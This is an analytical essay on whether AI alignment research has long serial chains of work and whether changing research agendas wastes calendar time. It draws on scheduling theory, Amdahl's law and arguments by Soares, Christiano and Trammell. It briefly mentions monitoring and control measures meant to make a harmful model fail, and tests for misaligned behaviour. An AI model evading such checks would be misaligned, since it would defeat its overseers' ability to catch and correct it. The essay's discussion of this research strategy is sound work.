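# Serial research time in AI alignment and the cost of changing agendas

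## The argument and the terms it uses

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Some alignment researchers argue that part of this work consists of ideas that each depend on the one before, so a larger staff cannot finish it sooner. If they are right, researchers who keep changing direction because they feel short of time may be wasting years that extra staff or money cannot replace.

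Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes current alignment research in *Returning to ARC*. Some researchers study how training shapes a model's behaviour in situations that did not occur in training. Others build monitoring and controls so that a model would fail if it attempted something harmful. Others design tests that reveal misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. Christiano thinks well of this work, but he sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Researchers would then need a different approach, and he believes they could do much of the thinking for it in advance.

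That kind of thinking usually takes the form of an agenda, which is a research programme with its own problem statement, concepts and methods, meant to run for years. ARC's agenda starts from the problem that nobody can explain why a neural network works, so nobody can predict when it will stop working. Its central concept is the mechanistic explanation, an account of how the computation inside a network produces the network's behaviour. ARC hopes to find such explanations automatically, use them to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, and use those predictions to write a better loss function, the score that training tries to minimise. Each step depends on the result of the previous one.

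A pivot means leaving one agenda for another before the first has reached its result. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, announced a pivot from the aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks to problems where partial understanding already helps. Swapping one algorithm for another within the same agenda is not a pivot in this sense.

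### Why researchers speak of a deadline

Timelines are estimates of when AI will become powerful enough that unsolved alignment problems do serious harm. Short timelines now put this a few years away. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and concluded that preparation should begin at once because it could itself take years or decades. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* uses the term for a scenario in which AI does all AI research and development by the end of 2027.

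Informed people disagree widely about the date. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI comparable to a country of highly intelligent people possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Governments and companies might postpone the date, but Christiano expects an effort to delay it to gain months or years rather than decades, and he thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of only 6 to 12 months, with AI systems doing the research. The paper disputes their assumption that alignment research will become more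 productive in step with AI capabilities.

### Person-years and calendar time

Managers usually count research in person-years, which add up everyone's labour, but a deadline falls on a date. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the example of a skyscraper, whose builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next, so the time they need depends on more than the total labour.

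Suppose the skyscraper has forty storeys, the concrete of each storey needs a week to harden, and the total work, from the frame to the wiring, is 200 person-years. A hundred workers would need two years and two hundred would need one. Four hundred could do that much work in six months, but the frame alone takes forty weeks. Those forty weeks are the serial depth, which is the calendar time taken by the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and so the shortest time in which any number of people could finish. Wiring and plumbing are mostly parallelisable work, which many people can do at the same time on different floors.

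Now suppose the owner moves the project to another site after twenty weeks. The owner can take the drawings and cranes but not the twenty storeys, and hiring more builders at the new site will not recover the twenty weeks. Researchers who change agendas likewise have to consider carry-over and ramp-up time. Carry-over is the share of the progress made on the old agenda that still counts on the new one. Ramp-up time is the time a researcher or team needs on a new agenda before making progress on it.

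### The five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Some alignment progress has large serial depth.
2. More people or more computing cannot shorten that part much.
3. A pivot discards most of the serial progress made.
4. Urgency makes pivots frequent.
5. The time left is too short to rebuild what was discarded.

Therefore frequent pivots use up the scarcest input that alignment research has.

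This argument's claims about serial depth are more than a decade old. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2013 that the most likely obstacle to safe AI was the serial depth of the theory it required, while developers of unsafe AI could more easily divide their work. In 2014, Ord listed serial depth as a reason to start some research early, though he called it the factor he was "least certain of" and noted that examples from business ran to a couple of years at most. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argued in 2022 that serial time is the bottleneck, so research that brings powerful AI closer usually does more harm than good, even if it also speeds up the alignment work that can be done in parallel.

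Yudkowsky, Ord and Soares were writing about when to spend effort and whether faster progress in AI is welcome, and none of them discussed pivots. Someone can agree with all three and still think that researchers lose little when they change agenda. Inferring that pivots are costly because serial time is scarce requires separate evidence about what researchers lose when they move and how often they do so.

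No single text appears to contain all five premises. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, comes closest to premises 4 and 5. The author has seen people give up projects that might have peaked in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. This is a personal observation about projects of any sort, given without cases or counts, and it does not involve serial depth. Anna Salamon had described a related habit in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), where people who regard AI risk as an emergency give up sleep, leisure and wide reading to produce more now. She argues that this trade can make sense over five hours but rarely does over a year, especially when nobody has an accurate map of how to solve the problem. Her subject was burnout and personal capacity.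 It is plausible that the same pressure also makes people drop research agendas, but her essay does not establish this.

### How the premises fit together

An invented case makes the logic easier to check. A researcher is four years into an agenda with a serial depth of ten years. If she stays, she needs six more. If she pivots to another agenda of the same depth, spends a year on ramp-up and carries over a quarter of her progress, she needs 1 + 10 − 1 = 10 years. In general, if r is the ramp-up time, s the serial progress so far in years and c the carry-over, a pivot between agendas of equal depth postpones the result by

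r + (1 − c) × s

years. Here that is 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 4.

Whether the delay matters depends on the deadline. If dangerous AI arrives in eight years, the researcher succeeds only if she stays with her agenda. If it arrives in twelve, she has time to finish either agenda, and if it arrives in three, she fails whether or not she pivots. The argument therefore counts against pivoting only when the deadline falls between year six and year ten, a gap as long as the delay the pivot causes. Short timelines support premise 5, but if they are too short, they leave no time to finish the old agenda either. The argument gives a researcher who is sure of a 2027 deadline no reason to stay with a ten-year programme.

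Few people are sure of the date, so they need to consider the probability that the deadline falls inside the gap, and a median forecast is a poor guide to that. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that people treat the median as the moment after which their work no longer counts, and so ignore all the futures in which AI takes longer. Its deeper objection is that a project's value is the sum of what it achieves in all the years before the deadline, so a project can be worthwhile without being complete. This is true of work that produces benefits along the way, such as lobbying or better monitoring, but not of a theory that becomes useful only with its last step, which is the sort of work the five premises are about.

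The argument also tacitly assumes that the abandoned agendas would have succeeded, or at least were more likely to succeed than whatever replaced them. None of the premises implies this. If the ten-year agenda was a dead end, the researcher who left in year four lost those four years by starting it, and leaving saved her another six.

This is a lot to assume, since even committed researchers give their own agendas modest odds of success. Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 per cent. He still considers it a good bet, because success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding that out within 6 to 12 months. Researchers can leave such an agenda without losing much time. The hidden assumption matters more when an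 agenda gives no clear sign of success or failure for many years, because nobody can tell whether leaving it is premature or sensible.

### Accepting some premises and rejecting others

The premises are independent of one another, and people who worry about serial time have drawn different conclusions from it. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, fears that existing teams may not have enough serial time under short timelines, and proposes that the field parallelise its research more. Part of his plan is compatible with premise 2 despite the apparent conflict, because he also wants agendas that would fail for different reasons. Ten teams on ten agendas do not shorten any one chain of steps, but they improve the odds that one of the chains turns out to be short, or right. Premise 2 mentions computing because AI systems can now take over some of the technical work. Christiano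 partly supports the premise, since he expects that even very competent AI systems would have trouble dividing research among themselves over a very short calendar time.

One can accept large serial depth and still reject premise 3, on lost progress. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov grants that some lines of research have no hope of becoming practical for decades if humans do the work. His examples are decision theory and agent foundations, the theoretical study of systems that pursue goals. But he argues that an unfinished agenda still has value because AIs could later take it up, and the better people already understand it, the better they can direct an AI to continue it. Nesov had in mind agendas that the deadline cuts short, but his reasoning applies just as well to an agenda that its founders have dropped, provided they left a usable account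 of it. One commenter on the essay objected that AI agents will pursue an agenda only if somebody in charge assigns them to it, so an agenda without standing among the leaders of AI companies would be neglected. Another replied that outside researchers could assign the work themselves as long as at least one company sells access to a model near the frontier. If Nesov is right, a pivot interrupts serial progress but destroys much less of it than premise 3 implies.

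Premise 4 claims both that pivots are frequent and that urgency causes them, but pivots can have other causes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the DeepMind team changed course because more capable models had made new questions possible to study and because the ambitious version of the work had made disappointing progress. *The Field of AI Alignment* offers the fictional example of Alice, a new researcher who works for a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, and then moves to something else because the problem is hard. She would have moved on even with more time before the deadline. If most pivots resemble Alice's, they may still waste serial time, but calmer researchers and longer timelines would do little to prevent them. If pivots are rare, whatever their cause, the field loses little serial time to them, even if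 each one wastes a lot of it.

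## Serial depth and the limits of adding people

Premise 2 is that adding people or computing power cannot shorten the serial part of alignment research much. Computer scientists face the same problem when they divide a program among many processors, and they have worked out how much adding processors can help.

### Total work and serial depth

We can draw a project as a graph, with a dot for each task and an arrow from task A to task B wherever B needs A's result. The arrows never form a loop, since no task on a loop could start. Each task takes one person a fixed time, and a job that three people could share counts as three tasks. The total work, W, is the sum of the task times. The serial depth, D, is the largest sum of task times along any path that follows the arrows.

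In a hypothetical theory project, someone spends two years defining a concept. The definition then has to pass six independent test cases, each of which takes a year. Finally, someone needs three years to write a proof that draws on all six results. W is 2 + 6 + 3 = 11 person-years, and D is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 years.

However well a team of p people organises itself, it cannot do more than p person-years of work in a year, and it cannot finish before the longest chain does. The finishing time is therefore at least

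max(W/p, D).

There is also an upper limit, which goes back to a theorem that the mathematician Richard Brent published in 1974. If nobody stands idle while a task is ready to start, the team finishes in at most

(W − D)/p + D

years. To see why, suppose that somebody is idle. Every task that could start has then already started, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter, and this can go on for at most D years in total. The rest of the time everyone is busy, and the team gets through p person-years of work a year. In the worst case only one person works during the D years, which leaves W − D person-years for the whole team to do together.

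For the invented project the limits look like this, in years:

| People | Lower bound | Actual time | Brent's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 6.4 |

Anyone beyond the sixth person has nothing to do. One person needs W years and no team can finish in less than D, so the maximum speed-up is W/D, here 11/6 or about 1.8. Both bounds assume that workers are interchangeable and that working together takes no extra time, which makes large teams look faster than they would be.

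### Amdahl's law

A simpler and better-known rule bears the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a fraction f of a job can go S times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S).

The denominator is the new duration as a share of the old one. As S grows, f/S approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies this to science. If AI could do 40 per cent of scientific work 90 times faster, science as a whole would go only about 65 per cent faster. Infinitely fast AI would raise that to 67 per cent.

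Amdahl's law assumes that the slow share stays the same while the rest speeds up. Duraisamy concedes that this makes his calculation simplistic, since better AI might change the other bottlenecks too. In the economic model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the tasks that AI cannot yet do put a similar ceiling on research, but the ceiling rises as AI becomes more capable. Research gets close to the new ceiling only if there is enough computing power to run the AI. Hiring more people would also raise this ceiling, because it comes from a shortage of human labour, but it would not shorten a chain of dependent steps.

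The law also treats the slow share as a single block during which nothing else happens. If the serial part of a project is one chain, the slow share is D/W, and Amdahl's law gives the same finishing time as Brent's upper bound. The two finishing times differ when the serial work consists of several chains that can run side by side. Counting all the serial work as the slow share then makes the project look far slower than it has to be.

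### Soares's example

Soares's 2022 argument uses a numerical example in which aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into pieces that take one person five years each, so 180 people could do them all in five years. Soares thinks it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The remaining 100 person-years form four chains of 25 years each, and adding people can't shorten any of them.

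Soares treats a deadline 26 years away as just late enough, which makes sense only if the four chains can run side by side, though he does not say this outright. W is then 1,000 person-years and D is 25 years, so the greatest possible speed-up is 40-fold. Forty people would be enough to achieve it, with four taking a chain each and the other 36 doing five pieces each.

If each chain had to wait for the one before it, the 100 person-years would be one serial tenth of the project. The project could then be sped up at most 10-fold and would take at least a century, so a 26-year deadline would have been impossible to meet from the start.

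With 1,000 people, Brent's upper bound is 975/1,000 + 25, or 25.975 years. With 2,000 it is about 25.5 years, roughly half a year lower. No team can finish in less than 25 years, so doubling the field saves less than a year however the tasks are arranged. In Soares's example it saves nothing, because 1,000 people can already start all 180 pieces and all four chains on the first day.

The order of the work can matter much more. Suppose there are only forty people and they all begin with the five-year pieces, perhaps because these bring results sooner. Nobody is free to start on a chain until year 20, and the project ends in year 45 instead of year 25. Nobody has been idle while a task was waiting, so Brent's bound still holds (it is 49 years here), but the team has taken almost twice as long as necessary. Ord's advice to start serial work early matters most when people are scarce, since a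 field with people to spare could start everything at once.

Soares then supposes that some piece of research brings powerful AI forward by two years, from 26 years away to 24. All four chains would have finished with a year to spare, but now each is a year short. The field may by then have done 996 of the 1,000 person-years of work, including all of the parallelisable work and 96 years' worth of the chains, without getting any of the four results it needed.

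Soares uses this argument against researchers who speed up AI and defend their work by saying that it advances alignment even more. He thinks they use up serial time on progress that many people could have made in parallel anyway. He imagines one of them replying that the field will have far more people once a misaligned AI exists to study, since the best minds will take an interest and companies will have money at stake. Soares doubts that the world would react so sensibly. Even if it did, he says, the extra people would have only a handful of years, which is too short to complete a long chain of serial research.

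He made up these numbers for illustration and says that his real picture of the field is more complicated. He regards even 25 years as optimistic for the conceptual work he has in mind. The result also depends on the particular figures. Chains of 23 years would still finish in time after losing two years, and chains of 27 years would have missed even the original deadline. When nobody knows the deadline or the serial depth, bringing AI forward by two years lowers the chance of finishing in time by the probability that the last chain would have finished within those two years. That probability could be large or very small.

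In the comments on the essay, a reader raised a further difficulty with the inference. Building powerful AI is also a research project, and it may have a long chain of serial steps of its own. If so, alignment researchers who help only with the parallelisable part of AI development hardly bring the deadline closer, and so use up little serial time. Soares's conclusion follows only if AI development has few serial steps left, or if the research in question speeds those steps up. Yudkowsky's 2013 argument relied on a similar assumption. Neither the example nor its arithmetic supports that assumption.

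### Other reasons why extra people help less than expected

Doubling a team's size seldom doubles its speed. Serial depth is only one possible reason, and the others call for different remedies.

One limit on adding people is the time they spend coordinating. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which became known as Brooks's law. Experienced members have to stop and teach the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and twenty people form 190. Serial depth has a milder effect, because the extra people just have nothing to do. A manager can reduce the time spent coordinating by shrinking the team or dividing the work into more independent parts, but a smaller team gets through a chain of dependent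 steps no faster than a large one. Brooks treated strictly sequential work as a separate case and compared it to pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it.

Researchers also duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort, and suggests this effect as one interpretation. Economists often represent it by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. If the power is a half, four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes diminishing returns of this kind in its analysis of whether progress would accelerate once AI systems do AI research. On this assumption, each extra researcher adds less, but enough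 of them can still produce any speed, whereas serial depth sets a limit that no number of researchers can exceed. It takes careful measurement to distinguish steeply diminishing returns from a fixed limit. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, thinks that the gains from running many AI agents on a hard problem may even level off.

Putting several people on the same problem can still save time, however. Suppose one step in a chain is a search for a method that works, and each candidate takes a year to try and has a 10 per cent chance of success. A researcher who tries them one at a time will need ten years on average. A team that tries ten at once will need about a year and a half on average, but will try about fifteen candidates instead of ten. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, studied this exchange of money for time,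 assuming that people can identify many approaches in advance and that each has a low chance of success. The graph of tasks leaves out this possibility because it gives each task a fixed length. Extra people will help much less if researchers have to learn from each failure what to try next.

The length of a single experiment says little about serial depth unless one also knows what later work depends on its result. Twelve six-month experiments take half a year if they can all run at once, while twelve one-month experiments take a full year if the design of each depends on the result of the one before. A laboratory that buys more computing may therefore run many more experiments without finishing its longest chain of dependent experiments any sooner.

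A student may need five years of training before contributing to an agenda, but others can continue the chain in the meantime, and a laboratory can train a hundred students as quickly as one. Training therefore limits how fast a field can grow. Once the field has enough people, training limits how fast it can finish only if the next step needs someone who learned the field with the results of the last step already known. Soares suspects that some theoretical work is like this, in which case the years of training add to the length of the chain.

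### A ceiling on useful research effort

The graph of tasks suits a single project with a known plan. Economists who study research as a whole usually work with total inputs, and their standard models contain no serial depth. These models allow for diminishing returns, but they also imply that enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast at any moment. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He uses the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

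He proposes that research has two inputs and that the scarcer of them determines how much useful effort there is. Raw input consists of things like researchers and computing. The other input is what he calls parallelisation technology, meaning whatever allows people or machines to divide research, carry out the parts at the same time and put the results together. In symbols, if R is the raw input and P is the amount that present methods can put to use at once, the useful input is

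min(R, P).

If a laboratory has 1,000 researchers but its tools and organisation let only 300 of them work usefully at the same time, hiring another 1,000 adds no useful effort. Better tools that raise this limit, P, to 600 would double the useful effort without any hiring. One of Trammell's real examples is Anthropic's development of agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more computing.

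Trammell thinks that P has usually grown fast enough in the past for a simple lack of researchers to be the tighter limit. This might change if AI systems could do research by themselves, because a company could then increase the number of researchers extremely quickly. Standard models predict that progress may feed on itself at that point, since better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. If the returns to research are high enough for this to happen in a standard model, Trammell distinguishes three cases:

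- If parallelisation technology improves at least as quickly as research inputs grow, the standard prediction survives.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow, but faster than the technological frontier advances, progress still explodes, only later and more gradually.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

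Trammell's ceiling covers duplicated effort and the difficulty of coordination as well as serial depth. He says that a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that do not overlap and learn from each other's results. He expects AI to relieve some of these problems. Copies of a model can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. This might produce a large one-time increase in the number that can work together. The serial depth of experiments is harder to reduce, because some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but shortening each run requires a technical advance, such as faster chips.

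This gives premise 2 some support, but Trammell is writing about research and development in general and AI development in particular, and the implications for alignment are mixed. If a ceiling on parallel work slows down AI companies, powerful AI may arrive later or improve more slowly after it arrives, giving alignment researchers more calendar time. A low ceiling on alignment research alone would be much worse than a low ceiling on both alignment research and AI development.

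Trammell does not claim to know how high the ceiling is, and he says researchers have barely studied the question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The point at which extra agents begin to repeat one another's work or get in one another's way would give an idea of P, and repeating the test with better coordination software would show how easily P can rise. In the full paper behind the Epoch report, he also proposes taking a long series of past improvements to an algorithm and checking whether each one works without the others. Separate teams could have found independent improvements at the same time, while improvements that help only in combination probably had to come one after another.

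### How tools and knowledge change serial depth

Trammell's factory has a ceiling only as long as its engineers keep their present tools. With an accurate enough simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once instead of one after another. Similarly, the builders of the forty-storey skyscraper could cast its floors in a factory, let all forty harden in the same week, and then stack them. This would greatly reduce the building's serial depth without changing its number of storeys. D depends on the method used, and someone may find a method that lowers it.

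Some people could therefore shorten a chain without working on any of its steps. Suppose one researcher starts on one of Soares's 25-year chains while a second group spends five years building a tool that doubles the speed of every later step. After five years the researcher has 20 years of work left, which the tool cuts to ten, so the chain ends in year 15. Soares's example rules this out because it fixes the length of the chains in advance. Premise 2 is more likely to hold over a few years, when researchers mostly rely on existing tools, than over several decades. Even over decades the gain is uncertain because, as Trammell points out, raising the limit on parallel work is itself a research problem with the same constraints.

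Researchers can also start a step before they have the result it depends on. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true, although the hypothesis itself is still unproven. A proof would establish all of those theorems immediately, but much of the work will lose its purpose if the hypothesis turns out to be false. An alignment team could likewise assume that a reliable method for reading a model's goals will eventually exist, and work out now how to use it in training. This removes a dependency from the critical chain at the risk of wasted labour, a risk worth taking when people are plentiful and time is short. It works only if researchers can already state the missing result precisely enough to build on it.

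New knowledge can also make a chain longer. A builder can work out the serial depth of a skyscraper from the plans, but researchers have no such plans and often learn that a step is necessary only after failing without it. They also learn which problems deserve attention partly from work that many people do in parallel, so they cannot always identify the longest chain at the start and assign the best people to it. Any estimate in years of the serial depth of alignment therefore rests on guesses about which steps are needed and in what order.

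## Which kinds of alignment work are serial

Premise 1 is that some alignment progress has large serial depth. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over an early version of it in 2013, when there were hardly any capable AI systems to study and both had to rely on their intuitions about the problems.

### The 2013 exchange

Yudkowsky asked whether faster economic growth is good for the world. He expected Friendly AI, his term for AI whose goals would be good for humanity, to take more mathematics and insight than other AI. Developers who ignored the problem of giving AI good goals could assemble a system from many separately built pieces and would gain more from raw computing power, so he thought growth would help them more than it helped the people working on safety. He said he would rather live in a world where unfriendly AI arrives by default in 2055 than in one where it arrives in 2035. The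 main obstacle he had in mind was developing a theory of stable self-improvement, which would explain how an AI could rewrite itself many times without changing its goals.

Christiano replied in the comments that this conclusion needed a long list of claims to be true together. He counted five:

- The future depends above all on whether powerful AI is friendly.
- Such AI will arrive quite soon, and the relevant work has already begun.
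- The outcome turns mainly on having a theory of goal stability.
- Serial depth is what makes that theory hard compared with other AI work.
- One year of extra growth noticeably changes how parallel the relevant research is.

He did not see how anyone could give any of the five a probability above 50 per cent, and he put all five together at less than 1 per cent.

Yudkowsky objected that almost anything looks improbable once you divide it into enough steps, and he gave his own odds. He put the first claim at between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 and the last at 10 to 1 or better, and he considered the date irrelevant. He merged the two claims about theory into one, that Friendly AI contains problems that need insight and are harder to divide up than ordinary AI work, and gave it odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, or 67 to 80 per cent. Multiplying his three estimates, with 10 to 1 for the last, gives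 roughly 50 to 66 per cent, compared with Christiano's 1 per cent at most.

Much of that gap concerns economic growth and the importance of AI. Only the merged claim bears on premise 1, and Yudkowsky called it the main weak point of his case. He needed safety research to be more serial than AI development, whereas premise 1 requires only that some safety research be very serial.

Christiano thought that Yudkowsky was assuming a particular picture of how AI becomes safe. There might be two approaches to AI, one of which happens to turn out well, or there might be many, and people have to work out in advance which are safe. Christiano argued that parallel work does no harm in most such pictures and helps in some. He compared the situation to building a dam. Understanding the dam before building it may matter most for safety, but it would be odd to conclude that more engineers make an unsafe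 dam more likely. The comparison is persuasive if the people who build AI also come to understand it, but Yudkowsky was worried that builders could succeed without understanding what they had built.

Another reader pointed out that a field can be short of labour long before serial depth limits it. Semiconductor research had so much money that extra staff would probably have added little, while the safety field was tiny and could probably still have benefited from them. This is compatible with premise 1, but it makes slow progress in a small field poor evidence of serial depth.

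Katja Grace, who later co-founded the AI futures research group AI Impacts, argued that economic growth has the opposite effect from the one Yudkowsky claimed. If the economy grows but the population does not, each person does more work in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would have done in parallel, and the field replaces experienced people with beginners less often. Her examples were self-driving cars and better coffee lids, which leave researchers more time for research. She conceded that the argument fails if growth speeds up most activities but not thinking. A theorist who no longer has to drive to work gains several hours a week, but may still need two years to notice that a definition is wrong. AI developers also gain time, so safety research that proceeds faster may not finish any further ahead of the deadline.

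Christiano seems to have kept his doubts. A forum reader who cited him as the alternative view said that, in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he appears to reject the idea that safety research is less parallelisable. His comments on his own research in Wiblin and Harris's *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (2019) fit that position. He divided the open problems into three groups. One was the conceptual question of how to find an approach that keeps working as AI becomes more capable, and he thought the other two were well suited to experiments. One set would test whether people with enough time and resources could answer a very broad range of questions, and many participants can take part in such a study at once.

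He also told Wiblin and Harris that he had changed his mind about what alignment requires. He used to think an AI would have to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. By 2019 he thought it might be enough for an AI to respect people's short-term preferences, so that they stay informed and can correct its course later. If that is right, nobody has to complete a theory of human values before building the AI, which removes a long series of steps. Estimates of alignment's serial depth therefore depend on how much one thinks an aligned system has to get right from the start.

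### Soares's rule of thumb

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Soares wrote that alignment work is more parallelisable when it is close to observing the behaviour of present systems, because many people can observe at the same time, and more serial when it needs a good theoretical framework. He placed much of the alignment research of the time somewhere in between.

His clearest example of parallelisable work is what he calls AI psychologising, in which a very large number of people study an artificial mind and gradually learn what it is thinking and how. He says this depends on developers having learned to build comprehensible minds and on researchers having good tools for looking inside them, and he doubted that either would happen in time. If he is right about these conditions, AI psychologising can begin only after some difficult work that may not be parallelisable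 at all.

Soares thinks the most serial work is work that depends on having exactly the right concepts for thinking about minds. In the worst case, he thinks, the people who develop a framework cannot see past its faults. A new generation then has to grow up with the half-finished version, so that they know the subject well enough to understand what is still confusing but are young enough to find a different way of looking at it. Soares believes he sees this pattern in the development of mathematics and quantum physics. He argues that if alignment needs three such rounds, they will not fit into five years, however much enthusiasm there is by then.

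One commenter objected that these examples come from mathematics and theoretical science, whereas engineering often goes much faster under pressure. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, and that somebody first has to invent a framework for approaching it. After that, an enormous number of engineers could work in parallel on implementing it, making small improvements and meeting established targets.

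Both sides can be right about different parts of alignment. Companies now routinely train models to stop specific behaviors that evaluators have caught, which is engineering in the ordinary sense. Nobody has a comparable procedure for establishing that a model more capable than its overseers has the intended goals. The two sides disagree about how much of the whole problem people can solve by training away behaviors that evaluators catch.

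### Four tests

Closeness to observation is an imperfect guide to serial depth. A series of experiments in which each result determines the next design is as close to observation as research can be, and it is entirely serial. Four questions give a more direct answer:

1. Does the content of each step depend on the result of the last one?
2. Can someone hand the step to a newcomer in writing?
3. Do researchers agree on a measure of success?
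4. Is there a minimum waiting time?

If someone could have written the instructions for a step before the previous result came in, the step didn't depend on that result. The two steps merely happened in that order, perhaps because the same person did both.

Handing work over in writing matters because a step that requires years of shared background has to wait until one of the few people who have it is free. Soares's worst case is an extreme example, in which the work has to wait for the right person to be born and grow up.

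If researchers agree on how to measure success, a hundred teams can attempt the same step at once and everyone can see which attempt worked. Without an agreed measure, somebody with good judgement has to read every attempt, and reading a hundred of them may take longer than working in parallel saved.

Waiting times come from outside the research team. One example, from Trammell's report for Epoch AI, is the length of a training run. Researchers may also have to wait for a model that is capable enough to show the behaviour they want to study.

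Dependence determines how many steps a chain has, and waiting times determine how short each step can be. Whether work can be handed over in writing and whether there is an agreed measure affect how much extra people can help within a step. A chain of fifty dependent steps may take only a few months if each is a two-day experiment with a clear result, and a chain of four steps may take decades.

### Theory of agency and optimisation

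Theorists of agency try to say in general terms what it means for a system to have goals, form concepts and pursue an outcome. One current agenda is John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents. Two observers can predict the same data equally well while using different hidden variables to explain it. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell proved that, under certain conditions, one observer's hidden variables must be a function of the other's. They hope such results will show when an AI's internal concepts match human ones, which would matter for specifying a goal in terms of those concepts.

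The steps here depend heavily on one another. The theorems are about a particular definition, and if that definition misses what matters about concepts, most of the theorems have to change too. Translating such high-level mathematics into something a trained AI system can follow would take a further series of steps, and a reader of Soares's essay asked how anyone would do it.

Even so, some parts of the work are easy to hand to others. Wentworth and Lorell have offered cash prizes for settling certain conjectures. Once they have stated a conjecture precisely, a mathematician who has never thought about alignment can try to prove it, and other mathematicians can check the proof. They cannot delegate the choice of conjecture in the same way, because there is no agreed measure of which conjectures are worth proving. A definition can be elegant and lead to many correct theorems but still be useless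 for alignment.

*How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a forum discussion, collected ideas for getting around this. Brendan Long suggested relieving theorists of every unnecessary task, including cooking and mowing the lawn, and giving them experts who answer questions on demand. If someone's productive hours rise from 20 a week to 30, a chain of work that consists only of that person's thinking will take two-thirds as long. But this gain soon reaches a limit, because a person can think hard for only so many hours a day.

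Nathan Helm-Burger proposed a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, assuming that perhaps 1 per cent would succeed. Another participant liked the idea but doubted that it answered the question, since it amounts to many serial researchers working side by side in the hope that one succeeds. Another forum reader had simulated a similar situation, in which a few researchers have far better ideas than the rest, and found that the best result improved roughly in proportion to the number of people trying. Adding teams, like pursuing separate agendas, improves the odds of success but does not shorten any chain of serial work.

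It would help more if several theorists could lead work in the same direction to finish it sooner. Soares says he tried a few ways of arranging this and failed. Helm-Burger estimated from his time in academia that two competent researchers have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing an outlook on a new problem and working well together. This is one person's impression of how rarely theorists combine at present, and it does not establish that the steps themselves are impossible to divide.

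### Interpretability

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes mechanistic interpretability as a foundation for a possible future science of artificial minds, which suggests that the work requires a long series of steps, most of them still to come. But a commenter on Soares's essay understood him to mean that research on circuits in language models is parallelisable. Anthropic's work on circuit tracing gives some support to both views.

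The methods developed one after another. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers argued that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. This gave them a reason to train a second, smaller network to separate the concepts. They did this for a very small language model in 2023 and for a large commercial one in 2024. In 2025 they used related components to draw graphs of how concepts influence one another while a model produces an answer. Drawing those graphs would have made little sense before anyone could separate the concepts.

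Using the finished method, by contrast, can be done in parallel. A researcher needs a few hours to make sense of the graph for a short prompt, so a thousand researchers could study a thousand prompts in the same afternoon. They would not need to work at Anthropic, which has helped make the tools public. But they would run into the same limits as Anthropic's researchers, who reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Reading more graphs will not by itself produce a method that works for the rest.

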